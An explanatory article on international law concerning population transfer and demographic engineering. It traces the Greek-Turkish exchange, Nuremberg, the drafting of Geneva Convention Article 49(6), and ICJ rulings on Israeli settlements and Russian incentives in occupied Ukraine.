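# Prohibitions on population transfer and demographic engineering in international law

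## What are population transfer and demographic engineering?

Population transfer is the organised movement of people into or out of a territory by a government or other authority, using force or inducements. In demographic engineering, an authority deliberately and systematically changes the shares of different groups in a territory's population to strengthen some groups or weaken others. International law restricts both, strictly where a foreign army controls the territory and much more loosely elsewhere.

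The Iraqi governorate of Kirkuk shows why a government or party would try to change who lives in a region. Kirkuk holds an estimated 12 percent of Iraq's oil reserves, and Iraq's 2005 constitution promised a referendum on its status by the end of 2007 (in effect, on whether it would join the autonomous Kurdistan Region). Kurdish parties had by then become the dominant political force in Kirkuk. A claims commission could allocate property and land to returning Kurds. According to *Iraq after ISIL* (2017), a study from the Berlin research institute GPPi, thousands of Kurdish families moved into Kirkuk district after the announcement of compensation and land. Other communities felt that their own position was weakening. A decade after the deadline, nobody had scheduled the referendum.

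The case is complicated because many of these families were returning. From 1968 the Baath regime had deported Kurds, stopped others from returning, limited Kurdish property ownership and resettled hundreds of thousands of Arabs from elsewhere in Iraq. The inflow may have been an attempt to influence a referendum, redress for an earlier wrong, or quite possibly both, and nobody could tell which from the number of arrivals alone.

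### Definitions

*The human rights dimensions of population transfer, including the implantation of settlers* (Al-Khasawneh and Hatano, 1993), a United Nations human rights report, describes population transfer as the movement of people into or out of an area with the state's involvement. This includes the arrival of settlers as well as expulsion, which is what most people associate with the term. The state may be involved through military action, subsidies, planning decisions, laws or the recruitment of settlers. Its involvement may even be passive, which the report calls "malign neglect".

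They were less clear about whether a transfer must be intentional. They wrote that the word "transfer" implies purpose, yet they also referred to unintended results, and to transfers that have the effect *or* purpose of altering a territory's makeup. That wording covers both a purpose test, which forbids acts meant to change a population's makeup, and an effect test, which forbids acts that do change it, whatever the aim. A government that opens a mine in a minority region solely to extract ore, and staffs it with workers from the capital, passes a purpose test but may well fail an effect test.

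*Human rights and population transfer*, Al-Khasawneh's final report for the study, included seven criteria from an expert group that met in 1997. The group considered a transfer unlawful under international law if it met even one of them, for example if it was collective, deliberate, systematic, discriminatory, or without the full informed consent of the affected population. Read literally, this is far too wide, because a programme that moves willing villagers off a flood plain is both collective and deliberate. The criteria work better as warning signs than as a definition, though the one about consent is important. When a family accepts a grant to move, its consent does not cover the people already living at the destination, who are surely "affected" too.

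The term "demographic engineering" came into the law from political science. Şeker's *Forced Population Movements in the Ottoman Empire and the Early Turkish Republic* collects the main early definitions. John McGarry (1998) defined it as "the state-directed movement of ethnic groups as a technique of conflict regulation". Myron Weiner and Michael Teitelbaum (2001) required that the state induce the movement deliberately. Their definition excludes people who leave because the government failed to deal with a famine or because a new dam flooded their valley.

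The fullest legal definition so far is in a doctoral thesis, *Demographic Engineering and International Law* (Pelliconi, 2023), which defines demographic engineering as the intentional and systematic alteration of the composition of a territory's population, under the sponsorship of an authority, to strengthen or weaken certain identity groups. Unlike McGarry's, this definition does not require anybody to move, so it covers a birth policy aimed at one ethnic group. Because "authority" is broader than "state", the definition can also cover actions by a breakaway administration or an armed group that runs a province.

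The two terms therefore overlap only partly. The dam is a population transfer on the UN study's broad reading (the study discusses World Bank projects that displaced hundreds of thousands of people), but it is not demographic engineering. A baby bonus for one ethnic group is demographic engineering but not a population transfer. Subsidised settlement meant to outnumber the locals is both.

Pelliconi's thesis defines demographic engineering broadly enough to cover genocide and ethnic cleansing as well as housing grants. This breadth makes it easier to see that a single policy can use both mass murder and grants, but classifying an act as demographic engineering tells us little about how bad it is. The definition also makes no exception for undoing earlier engineering. If the Kurdish parties in Kirkuk meant the returns to strengthen the Kurds, the returns count as demographic engineering too.

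Some further terms belong to the law itself. An occupying power is a state whose armed forces control territory over which it has no recognised sovereignty. Whether an occupation exists is a question of fact, so a government cannot end one by calling the place a province, and the occupier is in law a temporary administrator who gains no title to the land. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids it to transfer its own civilians in, and the ICRC, the Red Cross body that watches over the Geneva Conventions, holds that the ban applies even to those who volunteer. A settler is a civilian who moves into a territory under a policy of the power that controls it. (Some writers count the settler's descendants born there as well, which matters a great deal two generations on.)

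Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status. For colonies, the UN General Assembly named three possible outcomes in 1960: independence, free association with an independent state, or integration into one. The right belongs to a *people*, a group with a claim to the territory, while the *population* is whoever lives there now. The two may be nearly the same when few people have moved in or out. After a settlement programme they differ, and someone has to decide which of them votes. According to GPPi, Iraq's constitution left Kirkuk's status to the will of its population, which creates an incentive to change the population first.

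### Four tools

In *Demographic engineering and the struggle for power*, the economist Bookman argues that a larger ethnic group gets more seats, better access to the civil service, the army and the police, more jobs and school places for its members, and more control over raw materials and industry where it dominates a region. Bookman describes the result as an inter-ethnic "war of numbers" and cites a list of about a dozen methods that the scholar Theodore Wright drew up for India, ranging from religious conversion and family planning to genocide. Nearly all of them involve moving people out, moving people in, changing births, or changing who is counted or where the border runs.

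Governments can move people out without using soldiers. The methods in Şeker's survey of the literature include selective taxes and restrictions on employment and property, which put economic pressure on people until they leave "voluntarily". In Kirkuk, the Baath regime used methods ranging from property limits and the dismissal of Kurdish civil servants to deportation and, in the 1980s, mass killing.

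Moving people in is at least as old. In September 1572 the Ottoman government ordered one family in ten from several Anatolian provinces to move to newly conquered Cyprus, and subsidised the move by exempting the settlers from taxes for two years. After the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, Ottoman officials settled Muslim refugees around non-Muslim communities to keep them from forming a majority. By the First World War, Şeker reports, the government wanted no non-Turkish group to make up more than 5 to 10 percent of a region's population. Modern programmes rely more on financial incentives. MERIP's *How the Fishing Industry Strengthened Morocco's Occupation of Western Sahara* (2022), for example, describes the tax advantages and housing policy behind Moroccan settlement there.

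Governments rarely write down the purpose of such a programme, but France did in New Caledonia, the Pacific territory it took in 1853. In July 1972 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer wrote to the minister responsible for overseas territories that France could avoid the nationalist claims of the indigenous people, the Kanak, only if residents from elsewhere became the majority. *France and New Caledonia* (Fisher, 2022) places the letter among French efforts to roll back local autonomy while nickel mining expanded. In the French text, included in Université Paris 1's *Consignes d'évaluation*, a dossier for a course on migration, Messmer wanted women and children to come, because men alone would have no long-term demographic effect, and wanted private firms to reserve jobs for immigrants. He added that the administration could see to this without regulations. Anyone who has to prove purpose in court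 depends on documents like this letter, which a policy carried out informally may not produce.

The same dossier excerpts a 2025 book by the anthropologist Benoît Trépied, who counts 40,000 arrivals between 1969 and 1976, half of whom stayed. The Kanak share of the population fell from 50 percent in 1956 to 40 percent in 1976, when the total population was 133,000. Without the 20,000 who stayed, the Kanak share in 1976 would have been roughly 47 percent, so by this crude estimate the arrivals account for most of the fall. These figures don't show how many of them would have come for the nickel boom without the letter.

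Changing births is slower, since a newborn cannot vote for eighteen years or so. Bookman calls encouraging one group to have more children a relatively non-intrusive method. It is also hard for a rule about transfer to reach, because a child born in a territory has not been transferred anywhere. (Preventing births is another matter: the 1948 Genocide Convention lists it among the acts of genocide, if the aim is to destroy the group.)

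The easiest form of demographic engineering is to change who is counted. Officials can redraw census categories, and Bookman reports that official sources in Bulgaria and Romania underestimated their minorities while the neighbouring "home" countries overestimated them. Minorities can also influence the figures. Albanians in Kosovo and Macedonia boycotted censuses, which left them free to claim larger numbers than a count might have shown. When a vote is coming, the electoral roll matters more than the census. New Caledonia's independence coalition boycotted a referendum in 1987 because people with only three years' residence could vote. Later agreements excluded more recent arrivals, and the roll is still disputed. Islands Business' *France expands New Caledonia voting rolls for June elections* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the French parliament added an estimated 10,569 locally born people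 to the roll for provincial elections, 4,145 of them with Kanak customary status and 6,424 under ordinary civil law.

A government can also move the border and leave everyone where they are. The partition of Ireland is the usual example. Writers often sort all these methods into "hard" and "soft", following the demographer Paul Morland, but sources define the labels differently. Pelliconi (2021) uses "hard" for violent methods such as forcible transfer and "soft" for administrative ones. The summary of Morland's work on Podcast Addict defines soft engineering as moving political or identity boundaries, as in Ireland, and counts even encouraged emigration and high birth rates as hard.

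### The arithmetic of reversing a majority

Suppose N people will vote and a share p of them, more than half, favour option A. A then has pN votes and its opponents have (1 − p)N, so A leads by (2p − 1)N. If more than (2p − 1)N newcomers arrive and all vote against A, A loses. With 100,000 voters and p = 0.6, A leads by 60,000 to 40,000, so 20,000 newcomers would produce a tie and 20,001 would defeat A.

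Expelling A's supporters has the same threshold as bringing in settlers. Removing 20,001 of them leaves A with 39,999 votes against 40,000. The two methods can also be combined, so 10,000 expulsions and 10,001 settlers would change the result too. If a rule forbids only expulsion, a government can still win by bringing in settlers.

Real newcomers don't all vote one way. If a share q oppose A and the rest support it, each newcomer shifts the margin by only 2q − 1 votes on average, and the number needed rises to (2p − 1)N / (2q − 1). At q = 0.8, that is a little over 33,000 instead of 20,000. This is one reason to recruit settlers whose loyalty is predictable, or to give them something to lose if A wins.

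Expulsion and settlement also have equal effects only when a simple majority decides the vote. Suppose independence needs two-thirds of the vote, and 75,000 of 100,000 voters support it. An authority could block it by settling just over 12,500 opponents, because 75,000 is exactly two-thirds of 112,500. To block it by expulsion, the authority would have to remove just over 25,000 supporters. Under this supermajority rule, a common type of safeguard against rash decisions, each settler therefore has twice the effect of each expulsion.

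Redrawing a border can reverse the result of a vote without anyone moving. In the earlier example, A wins by 60,000 to 40,000. Removing a district where A would win by 26,000 to 4,000 leaves an electorate that votes against A by 36,000 to 34,000.

Another way to reverse the result is to persuade 10,001 of A's supporters to change their minds (half as many as before, since each switch takes a vote from A and adds one to the other side). Election campaigns try to do this, and nobody wants to ban them. So turning a majority into a minority can't be all that is wrong with the other methods.

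### The law that applies

Four bodies of law bear on these practices. The law of occupation binds a state whose army holds foreign territory. Human rights law protects people against expulsion and discrimination by any government, including their own. International criminal law punishes individuals responsible for the most serious cases, and the law of self-determination protects a people's say over its political status. These bodies of law only partly overlap. Vareikis (2012), in a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, concluded that no single legal principle covers every enforced transfer. For instance, the return of Kurds to Kirkuk and the migration to New Caledonia during its nickel boom both fall outside the law of occupation, because neither Iraq nor France was acting as an occupying power there.

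Much of the argument over these rules draws on the work of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, especially its advisory opinions. An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question from the General Assembly or another authorised UN body. It does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but it carries great weight as a statement of the law. The ICJ can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, but it can give an advisory opinion about an occupation even if the occupying power objects.

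## How did population transfer come to be prohibited?

### The exchange of 1923

In the early twentieth century, many diplomats regarded population transfer as a way to make peace. Their model was the exchange of minorities between Greece and Turkey. Greece had landed troops in Anatolia in 1919 and lost the war that followed. In January 1923, during the peace talks at Lausanne, the two governments signed a convention that made the exchange compulsory. Turkish nationals of the Greek Orthodox religion had to move to Greece, and Greek nationals who were Muslims had to move to Turkey. They could not return to live without permission from the government of the country they had left. The convention exempted the Greeks of Constantinople and the Muslims of Western Thrace. Those who moved lost their old nationality and acquired that of their new country on arrival, and a mixed commission was to value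 the property they left behind.

Religion alone determined who went where, so Turkish-speaking Christians went to Greece and Greek-speaking Muslims to Turkey. BADIL's *Prohibition, Prosecution and Impunity for the Crime of Population Transfer*, an article from a Palestinian refugee-rights organisation, puts the numbers at about 1.5 million Greeks and half a million Muslims. Other counts are lower, at around 1.3 million and 350,000. Most of the Christians had already fled in 1922, before the convention was signed, so its main effect on them was to prevent their return.

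Diplomats nevertheless thought the population exchange between Greece and Turkey had worked. It removed minorities whose protectors across the border could use them as a reason to interfere. It also secured territory. By League of Nations figures, Greeks rose from 43 percent of the population of Greek Macedonia in 1912 to 89 percent in 1926. Greece and Turkey signed a treaty of friendship in 1930. In 1937 a British commission under Lord Peel recommended partitioning Palestine, with an exchange of populations there too, and wrote of Greece and Turkey that "the ulcer has been clean cut out". BADIL reports that some Zionist leaders also cited the Greek-Turkish exchange as a legal precedent.

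Governments could even present such an exchange as a rescue. Goebel (1993), in *A Unified Concept of Population Transfer (Revised)*, mentions the wish to "save" a threatened minority abroad by inviting it in. But the diplomats judged success by relations between the two states, so the losses of the people who moved hardly counted. At Lausanne, Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, called the exchange "a thoroughly bad and vicious solution", though he went along with it.

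### Was wartime deportation already illegal?

Deportation by an invading army is different from an exchange by treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether it was already unlawful in 1939. *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, describes the ban as long-standing. It cites the Lieber Code, the rules that the Union army received in 1863, and the 1919 report of a commission on responsibility for the First World War. However, the Code was one army's order, and the report made only recommendations. The Hague Regulations of 1907, the main treaty rules on occupation at the time, don't mention deportation.

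The historian Ben-Nun (2020), in *The Fourth Geneva Convention for Civilians*, argues the opposite, that international law did not yet prohibit deportation as such. He quotes the ICRC lawyer Jean Pictet, who thought the Hague drafters left out a ban because the practice seemed to have died out. German legal advisers whom the ICRC consulted after the war also found no ban in the Hague rules. Their reading was probably not self-serving, since its main author, Conrad Roediger, had tried to confront the Nazi state over its treatment of the Jews.

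According to BADIL, some lawyers date the prohibition to 1932, when the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that his government would not recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria. But his announcement was about who owned territory, and does not directly establish a rule about moving people. The safest conclusion is that a custom against wartime deportation had some support by 1939, but no treaty in force stated it explicitly.

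### German colonisation and the Nuremberg trials

Germany began with treaties, much as Greece and Turkey had. From October 1939 it made agreements with Estonia, Latvia and other governments to bring their ethnic Germans "home". It then settled many of them in western Poland, which it had just conquered and annexed. In the Warthegau, the annexed region around Poznań, Germans had made up about 16 percent of the population before the war. The SS expelled Poles and Jews to make room for more Germans. A Baltic German family might leave home under an international agreement and end up on a farm from which the police had just evicted a Polish family.

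Germany's plans for the lands further east were far larger. Between 1940 and 1942, SS planners, among them the agronomist Konrad Meyer, drew up several versions of the Generalplan Ost (General Plan East). One version proposed removing about 31 million people from Poland, the Baltic countries and the western Soviet Union over some thirty years, and settling Germans in their place. Germany never controlled the area for long enough to do this, but it began around Zamość in south-eastern Poland, where the SS expelled about 110,000 Poles from November 1942.

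The governments of the occupied countries responded during the war. In 1942 nine of them, in exile in London, issued a declaration on German war crimes that listed "mass expulsions". That October the Polish cabinet in exile decreed life imprisonment or death for German crimes that caused "deportation or transfer of population".

The Allies listed deportation as a crime in the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which they set up in 1945 to try the leading German war criminals. Article 6(b) made it a war crime to deport civilians from occupied territory for any purpose. Article 6(c) made the deportation of "any civilian population" a crime against humanity, but only if it was connected with another crime that the tribunal could try, such as waging an aggressive war. The indictment also separately charged the defendants with "Germanisation", for deporting non-German inhabitants and bringing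 in thousands of German colonists. In its judgment of 1946, the tribunal found that the crimes in Poland and the Soviet Union were part of a plan to get rid of whole populations so that Germans could colonise their land. It also rejected the defence that Germany had annexed some of these territories and so no longer had to obey the rules of occupation there.

BADIL's conclusion that Nuremberg set the precedent for the later ban on settlement is only partly right. Although the judges condemned the colonisation as a whole, the charter listed deportation but not settlement. The arrival of the Germans mattered mostly as the motive for removing the Poles, and it is hard to tell from these cases how a court would have judged settlers who moved onto empty land. A later American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted several SS officials for their part in resettlement. In 1948 it acquitted another defendant,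 Konrad Meyer, of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and found him guilty only of belonging to the SS.

### Potsdam

On 2 August 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union announced at Potsdam that the German populations still in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary would have to move to Germany in an "orderly and humane" manner. Six days later the same three governments and France signed the Nuremberg charter, which listed the deportation of civilians as a war crime and a crime against humanity.

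Some twelve million Germans left eastern Europe. That count usually includes people who fled the advancing Soviet army and people whom local authorities drove out before the Potsdam conference, though Ben-Nun attributes the whole number to the expulsions that followed it. In November 1945 the Allies adopted a schedule for moving another 6.65 million. Geoffrey Harrison, the British official who drafted the Potsdam provision, later explained that it was meant to bring the ongoing expulsions under Allied control, not to approve them. Even so, the three governments did not call the expulsions unlawful. They asked Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary to suspend them until the occupation authorities in Germany could work out how to distribute the arrivals.

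The Nuremberg charter and the Potsdam agreement can be formally reconciled. The tribunal could try only people who had acted for the European Axis countries, and the war-crimes clause protected civilians in occupied territory, whereas Czechoslovakia was expelling people from its own. But if the charter had expressed a general rule against uprooting populations, the states that wrote it would have plainly breached it at Potsdam. The law in 1945 is better described as making deportation a crime when an aggressor did it to a conquered people, while leaving it available as a policy when the victors agreed on it. References to deportation were also removed from earlier drafts of the 1948 Genocide Convention.

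Lawyers only gradually began to ask whether the people being moved had agreed. At Lausanne, only the two governments' consent had mattered. Goebel points to the 1952 session of the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, which expressed concern about whether transfers were voluntary.

### How the sixth paragraph got into Article 49

Work on the Fourth Geneva Convention began before the Second World War. In 1934 the ICRC presented a draft treaty on enemy civilians to a Red Cross conference in Tokyo that forbade an occupier to deport people from occupied territory. Switzerland planned a diplomatic conference for early 1940, but the war prevented it. The ICRC's *Drafting history 1949 Geneva Conventions* dates the resumption of this work to a memorandum of 15 February 1945, which asked governments for help in extending the treaties to civilians. In 1947 a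 meeting of government experts strengthened the ban on deportation so that it applied whatever the motive. None of these drafts prohibited an occupier from moving its own people into occupied territory.

The ban on transferring people into occupied territory came from Georg Cohn, the Danish delegate to the Red Cross conference in Stockholm in August 1948. He proposed that an occupying power should not deport or transfer into occupied territory part of its own population or the population of another territory it occupied. He said the ban's sole purpose was to protect the inhabitants of an occupied state from an "invasion of other peoples".

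Ben-Nun has reconstructed the short debate from the conference records. Claude Pilloud, for the ICRC, opposed the idea. He thought that it concerned the occupier's responsibilities, over which the ICRC had no control, and that the convention should concentrate on people expelled from their country. Frede Castberg of Norway supported Cohn, arguing that the newcomers would "require feeding". The United States came round to the proposal the next day. Canada abstained, and its delegate said that the convention was not meant to dictate how states conducted warfare.

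Cohn was presumably thinking of German colonisation, but Denmark also had a more immediate experience. Ben-Nun writes that by the end of the war the country was host to some 300,000 German refugees, whom an impoverished population had to feed. Most of them had arrived while Germany still occupied Denmark, and they had come to escape the Soviet army rather than to replace the Danes. This fits Castberg's remark about food very well. It also suggests that the delegates saw the influx as harmful even if the occupier expelled nobody to make room.

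Ben-Nun himself has a more ambitious explanation. Cohn had argued since 1922 that states should refuse to recognise conquest, and Ben-Nun reads the paragraph as a continuation of that campaign, meant to stop an occupation from hardening into annexation. It would fit what Arai-Takahashi, a professor of international law, found in the drafting records of the main treaties, namely a general assumption that occupation is provisional. However, the evidence for this motive comes mostly from Cohn's earlier career. In the remarks that Ben-Nun quotes from Stockholm, Cohn spoke about protecting the inhabitants and did not mention sovereignty. (He was certainly not aiming at Israel, which was three months old. *Danish Delegate Cohn and Article 49, par 6 of the Geneva Convention*, a blog post about his background, cites his daughter's description of him as a strong supporter of Zionism.)

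A drafting committee then shortened the proposal. In the version the conference adopted, the ban on bringing people into occupied territory covered only the occupier's "own civil population". It omitted Cohn's words about the population of other occupied territories, so the literal text did not prohibit an occupier from moving in people who were neither its own nor local. The word "civil", which became "civilian" in 1949, made clear that the paragraph excluded soldiers.

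The diplomatic conference met in Geneva from April to August 1949. According to Ben-Nun, it never discussed the sixth paragraph of Article 49, because all the states present, including Canada, already supported it. This left later lawyers with very little discussion to interpret. The delegates did not define "transfer". The first paragraph of the article prohibits "forcible" transfers out of the territory, but the sixth omits that adjective. Nobody at Stockholm seems to have asked whether the ban covered a government that merely offers cheap land to volunteers. The paragraph also has no provision for settlers who have already arrived. The convention treated the two directions of movement unequally as well. It listed the unlawful deportation or transfer of protected people among its "grave breaches", which states must prosecute, but settlement was not added until a further treaty, Additional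 Protocol I, in 1977.

### The colonies

Several states that voted for this text ruled territories with large settler populations. Burra (2026), in *The adoption of the 1949 Geneva Conventions*, argues that the convention carried forward older colonial exclusions. The law of occupation developed in nineteenth-century Europe to protect a defeated state's sovereignty until the peace settlement. European lawyers held that colonised peoples had no sovereignty or only partial sovereignty to protect, so a colony did not count as occupied. The 1907 Hague Regulations therefore did not need to exclude colonies by name. The Fourth Geneva Convention relies on their definition of occupation, and Burra concludes that it inherited the same limits.

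The drafts of another provision show that the omission was deliberate. Common Article 3, which sets minimum rules for wars inside a single country, appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. In 1947 the government experts wanted it to cover civil war in the "home or colonial territory" of a state, and the draft submitted to Stockholm listed "colonial conflicts". Some Western states objected, and the Stockholm conference, which also added the ban on settlement, removed the reference. Burra adds that keeping it would not have solved the underlying problem, since treating an anti-colonial war as a civil war already assumes that the colony belongs to the coloniser.

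Burra's argument also applies to settlers, though Burra doesn't discuss them. France regarded Algeria as part of France, and close to a million Europeans lived there in the early 1950s. As occupation was generally understood in 1949, the sixth paragraph gave Algerians no protection against further arrivals. It didn't protect the Kanak either when Messmer wrote his 1972 letter about making them a minority in New Caledonia.

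The point about definitions seems right, though the exclusion came from how states understood sovereignty and not from the words of Article 49, which made it easier to undo. Once states accepted that colonised peoples had a right of self-determination, they could apply the article's neutral wording to a territory like Western Sahara without amending it. They did change the text for wars against colonial rule. Additional Protocol I classified armed struggles against "colonial domination" as international conflicts, which brought them under the full Geneva rules. By then most colonies were independent, and Burra accepts that the change had little practical effect.

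## What does Article 49(6) forbid?

The sixth paragraph of Article 49 is a single sentence with no exceptions: "The Occupying Power shall not deport or transfer parts of its own civilian population ..." Most of the disagreement since 1949 has been about the undefined word "transfer", but the other words matter too.

### Whom and where the rule covers

The duty falls on the occupying state. A citizen who moves into occupied territory without the state's help does not break the convention, but the state may break it by helping citizens move there. Every state has ratified the Fourth Geneva Convention, so no occupier can claim it never accepted the rule.

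Theodor Meron, then legal adviser to Israel's foreign ministry, relied on the exclusion of soldiers in September 1967, three months after Israel captured the West Bank and other territories. He advised the government that civilian settlements there would violate the convention. If it wanted to place citizens on the land, military bodies would have to do so on clearly temporary bases. He also warned that others would see settlement in the Etzion Bloc, south of Jerusalem, as evidence that Israel intended to annex the area. The government ignored the advice, which became public only in 2006, after the historian Gershom Gorenberg found it in the state archives.

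Who belongs to "its own civilian population" is less clear. Elsewhere the convention relies on nationality, defining "protected persons" as people in the hands of a power of which they are not nationals. Since the drafters wrote "population" here, the rule plausibly covers foreigners who had made their home in the occupying state. It less clearly covers workers whom the occupier recruits abroad and sends straight to the occupied territory. The text also sets no minimum number of people. "Parts" of a population suggests more than one family, but any government with a settlement policy will quickly move more people than that.

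Under the Hague Regulations, occupation begins when a hostile army actually has authority over the territory. The ICRC's 2025 Commentary, an article-by-article guide to the convention that replaces the 1958 edition, takes a "functional" approach. Just Security's *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (2026) explains that, under this approach, some of the rules on occupation already apply while troops are still invading. The ICRC's *Complying with IHL in large scale conflicts* (2026) applies this to the forcible transfer of local people. The earlier start makes little difference to settlement, because an army needs secure control before anyone can build houses.

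Under Article 6 of the convention, some provisions can lapse a year after military operations close, but Article 49 binds the occupier for as long as the occupation lasts. Annexing the territory doesn't end this obligation, because under Article 47 annexation cannot deprive protected persons of the convention's benefits. Russia declared four Ukrainian regions annexed in September 2022, but the parts it holds remain occupied territory.

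### The contrast with the first paragraph

The first paragraph of Article 49 protects the people who already live in the territory. It bans "individual or mass forcible transfers" of protected persons, and their deportation, "regardless of their motive" (text reproduced in the Foundation for Middle East Peace's *Fourth Geneva Convention, Article 49*).

| | First paragraph | Sixth paragraph |
|---|---|---|
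| People it concerns | Protected persons, mainly the local inhabitants | The occupier's own civilians |
| Direction | Out of the territory, or from place to place within it | Into the territory |
| Force | Transfers must be "forcible" | No mention of force |
| Motive | Expressly irrelevant | No mention of motive |
| Exception | Temporary evacuation, for the population's security or imperative military reasons | None |
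| Smallest case | One person | "Parts" of a population |
| Grave breach | Since 1949 | Since 1977, for parties to Additional Protocol I |

(The entry about one person follows Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war.)

The absence of the word "forcible" from Article 49(6) is the best textual evidence that the prohibition also covers settlers who move willingly. If "transfer" already implied force, the drafters would have had no reason to write "forcible" in the first paragraph of Article 49. However, both paragraphs refer to deportation as well as transfer, and "deport" does not normally describe a voluntary move. Dinstein (2011), in *Other major issues relating to belligerent occupation*, accepts that the overlap may cause some confusion.

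The sixth paragraph also lacks the phrase about motive. A government could therefore argue that its motive matters there, and that it may settle civilians for security reasons, for instance. Meron rejected this argument in his 1967 opinion, where he called the prohibition categorical and independent of the motives or purposes of the transfer. His reading is the more natural one, because the sentence mentions no purpose. On this reading, if a government moved its civilians into occupied territory, a court need not find that it wanted to change the makeup of the population or that it succeeded.

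### What counts as a transfer

The ICJ first interpreted the paragraph in 2004, in an advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the West Bank. The wall's route took in the great majority of the settlements, so the Court had to consider whether they were lawful. It held that the paragraph covers both forced transfers and any measures that an occupier takes to "organize or encourage" the movement of its own people into the territory. The Court therefore found that Israel's settlement policy breached the paragraph.

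The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* (2024), a second advisory opinion, went into much more detail. By then there were about 700,000 settlers, up from just over 400,000 in 2004. The Court found nothing in the paragraph's wording, context, purpose or drafting history to suggest that it covers only forcible transfer. The Court is right about the drafting history, but this adds only modest support because the debate at Stockholm was so short.

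The Court then cited extensive evidence that Israel had offered incentives for individuals and businesses to relocate to the West Bank, and for settlers to develop industry and agriculture there. It also counted Israel's legalisation of outposts, which are settlements that Israelis establish in violation of Israeli law. In February 2023, for example, Israel announced that it would legalise ten outposts in Area C, the roughly 60 percent of the West Bank that it controls directly under the Oslo Accords of the 1990s. The government had not organised these moves in advance, but approving them afterwards gives other groups reason to expect the same, and the Court held that this practice encourages transfer.

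Infrastructure is harder to use as evidence, because an occupier is responsible for keeping civil life going, and a road that settlers use may also take Palestinians to work. The Court quoted a UN estimate that Israel had spent billions of dollars on roads, water, power, schools and clinics "to encourage the expansion of settlements". It relied on the fact that the infrastructure was specially designed to accompany the settlements and tied them into Israel. Meron, returning to the subject in 2017, suggested that where a project might serve both groups, a credible and transparent process should at least establish that it does not harm the local population's rights.

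In its 2024 opinion, the Court also concluded that the ban applies whether or not the transfer displaces anyone, which settles the question the Nuremberg cases left open about settlers on empty land. Settling even empty land raises a second problem, because somebody owns it. Under the Hague Regulations an occupier may not confiscate private property, and it must manage public land for the benefit of the local population or, exceptionally, for the needs of its army. The Court found that Israel had expropriated land on a large scale and used it for settlers instead. It cited a UN commission's figure of more than 2,000 square kilometres in Area C since 1967.

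The Court read the paragraph most broadly when it held that Israel's "maintenance" of the settlers' presence also breaches it. The Court gave no separate argument for this. A transfer sounds like an event with an end, so it is hard to say that a government is still transferring somebody who arrived in 1985. But if only the arrival counted, an occupier could settle people quickly and then claim to be complying with the law from then on. The broader reading may also cover settlers' children born in the territory, since the state maintains their presence as it does their parents', though the Court did not mention them in this passage.

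When a transfer is unlawful, the settlers' needs also count for less under other rules. The International Court of Justice held that Israel cannot justify its use of the territory's natural resources by citing the settlers' needs. According to Just Security, the 2025 Commentary similarly says that an occupier may evacuate local people for their own safety, but not for the safety of settlers.

The Commentary agrees with the Court that the sixth paragraph is not restricted to forcible transfers, and extends the ban to indirect support such as inducement or facilitation. "Facilitation" may be slightly broader than "encourage", since an official who issues building permits to people already determined to come makes their move easier without persuading them. The Commentary does not bind states, and defenders of the settlements prefer the 1958 edition. That edition described the paragraph as a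 response to powers that had moved their own people into occupied territory during the Second World War for political and racial reasons, or to colonise it. The passage can support either side, since people may colonise territory willingly.

### Russian incentives in occupied Ukraine

If encouragement is enough, a court has to separate people whom the state encouraged from people who simply moved. *Beyond Forcible Relocation* (2026), a post by Veronika Vozniuk on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, examines this problem using Russia as the example. Russia offers its civilians preferential mortgages, employment programmes and tax benefits to make moving to occupied Ukraine more attractive, but does not force them to go. Vozniuk concludes that a person's choosing to move does not in itself prevent a breach, and that the question is whether the occupier encouraged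 settlement.

If a woman from Rostov moves to Mariupol to live with her husband, who grew up there, and neither of them uses a state programme, the state has not transferred her. If a teacher moves because a ministry offers a job and a relocation bonus, the state has transferred the teacher. A harder case is an engineer who would have moved anyway but takes a cheap mortgage offered under a state programme. To decide whether the state caused that move, a court would have to know what the engineer would have done without the mortgage, and it could hardly establish this for thousands of people. The ICJ's formula avoids this difficulty because it depends on the state's measures and their aim. Taken literally, it would cover even a mortgage scheme that attracted nobody.

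Measures that apply both at home and in occupied territory are harder to classify. Suppose a government offers the same mortgage throughout its country and extends the offer to the territory it occupies. This treats the territory as part of the country, which may be evidence of annexation, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer Mariupol to Rostov. A larger subsidy for the occupied territory would give people a reason to move there, while a subsidy open only to people who lived there before the war would not encourage newcomers. A workable test might be whether a programme offers outsiders better terms for moving to the territory than for staying at home. The Court has not laid down such a test, but it fits well with the Court's emphasis on incentives for relocation.

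Public employees are another difficult group. An occupier has to keep hospitals, schools and courts running, and may need some civilians from home to do so. A surgeon on a three-month posting looks more like part of the temporary administration than like a settler. The surgeon looks more like a settler if the family comes too and buys a flat with a state loan, but the text of Article 49(6) does not refer to length of stay.

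Newcomers also need somewhere to live. The Insider's *Russia declares more than 56,000 homes in occupied Ukrainian territory "ownerless"* (2026) reports figures published on 30 November by the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine. Russian authorities had declared more than 56,400 homes "ownerless", which allows them to be confiscated, and had already seized at least 6,500. Confiscating a private home breaches the Hague Regulations whoever moves in afterwards, but establishing a breach of Article 49(6) also requires knowing who gets the homes. dekoder's *Russische Besatzung in ukrainischen Wohnungen* (2026) draws on cases from Luhansk and Mariupol and describes how Russian citizens were deliberately settled there after the expropriations. The UN totals don't measure how often that happens, and some seized flats may go to local people whose own homes the war destroyed.

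### Arguments for a narrower rule

Israel's foreign ministry has argued that Jews who voluntarily establish homes in their ancient homeland are not comparable to the forced population transfers that the paragraph was meant to stop. *Thematic organisation of the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*, by Murphy, Chowdhury and colleagues, includes an extract from Vice-President Julia Sebutinde's dissent, in which she makes a similar argument. She wrote that the Court had no evidence that the Israeli government had forced any of its citizens to move, except possibly soldiers.

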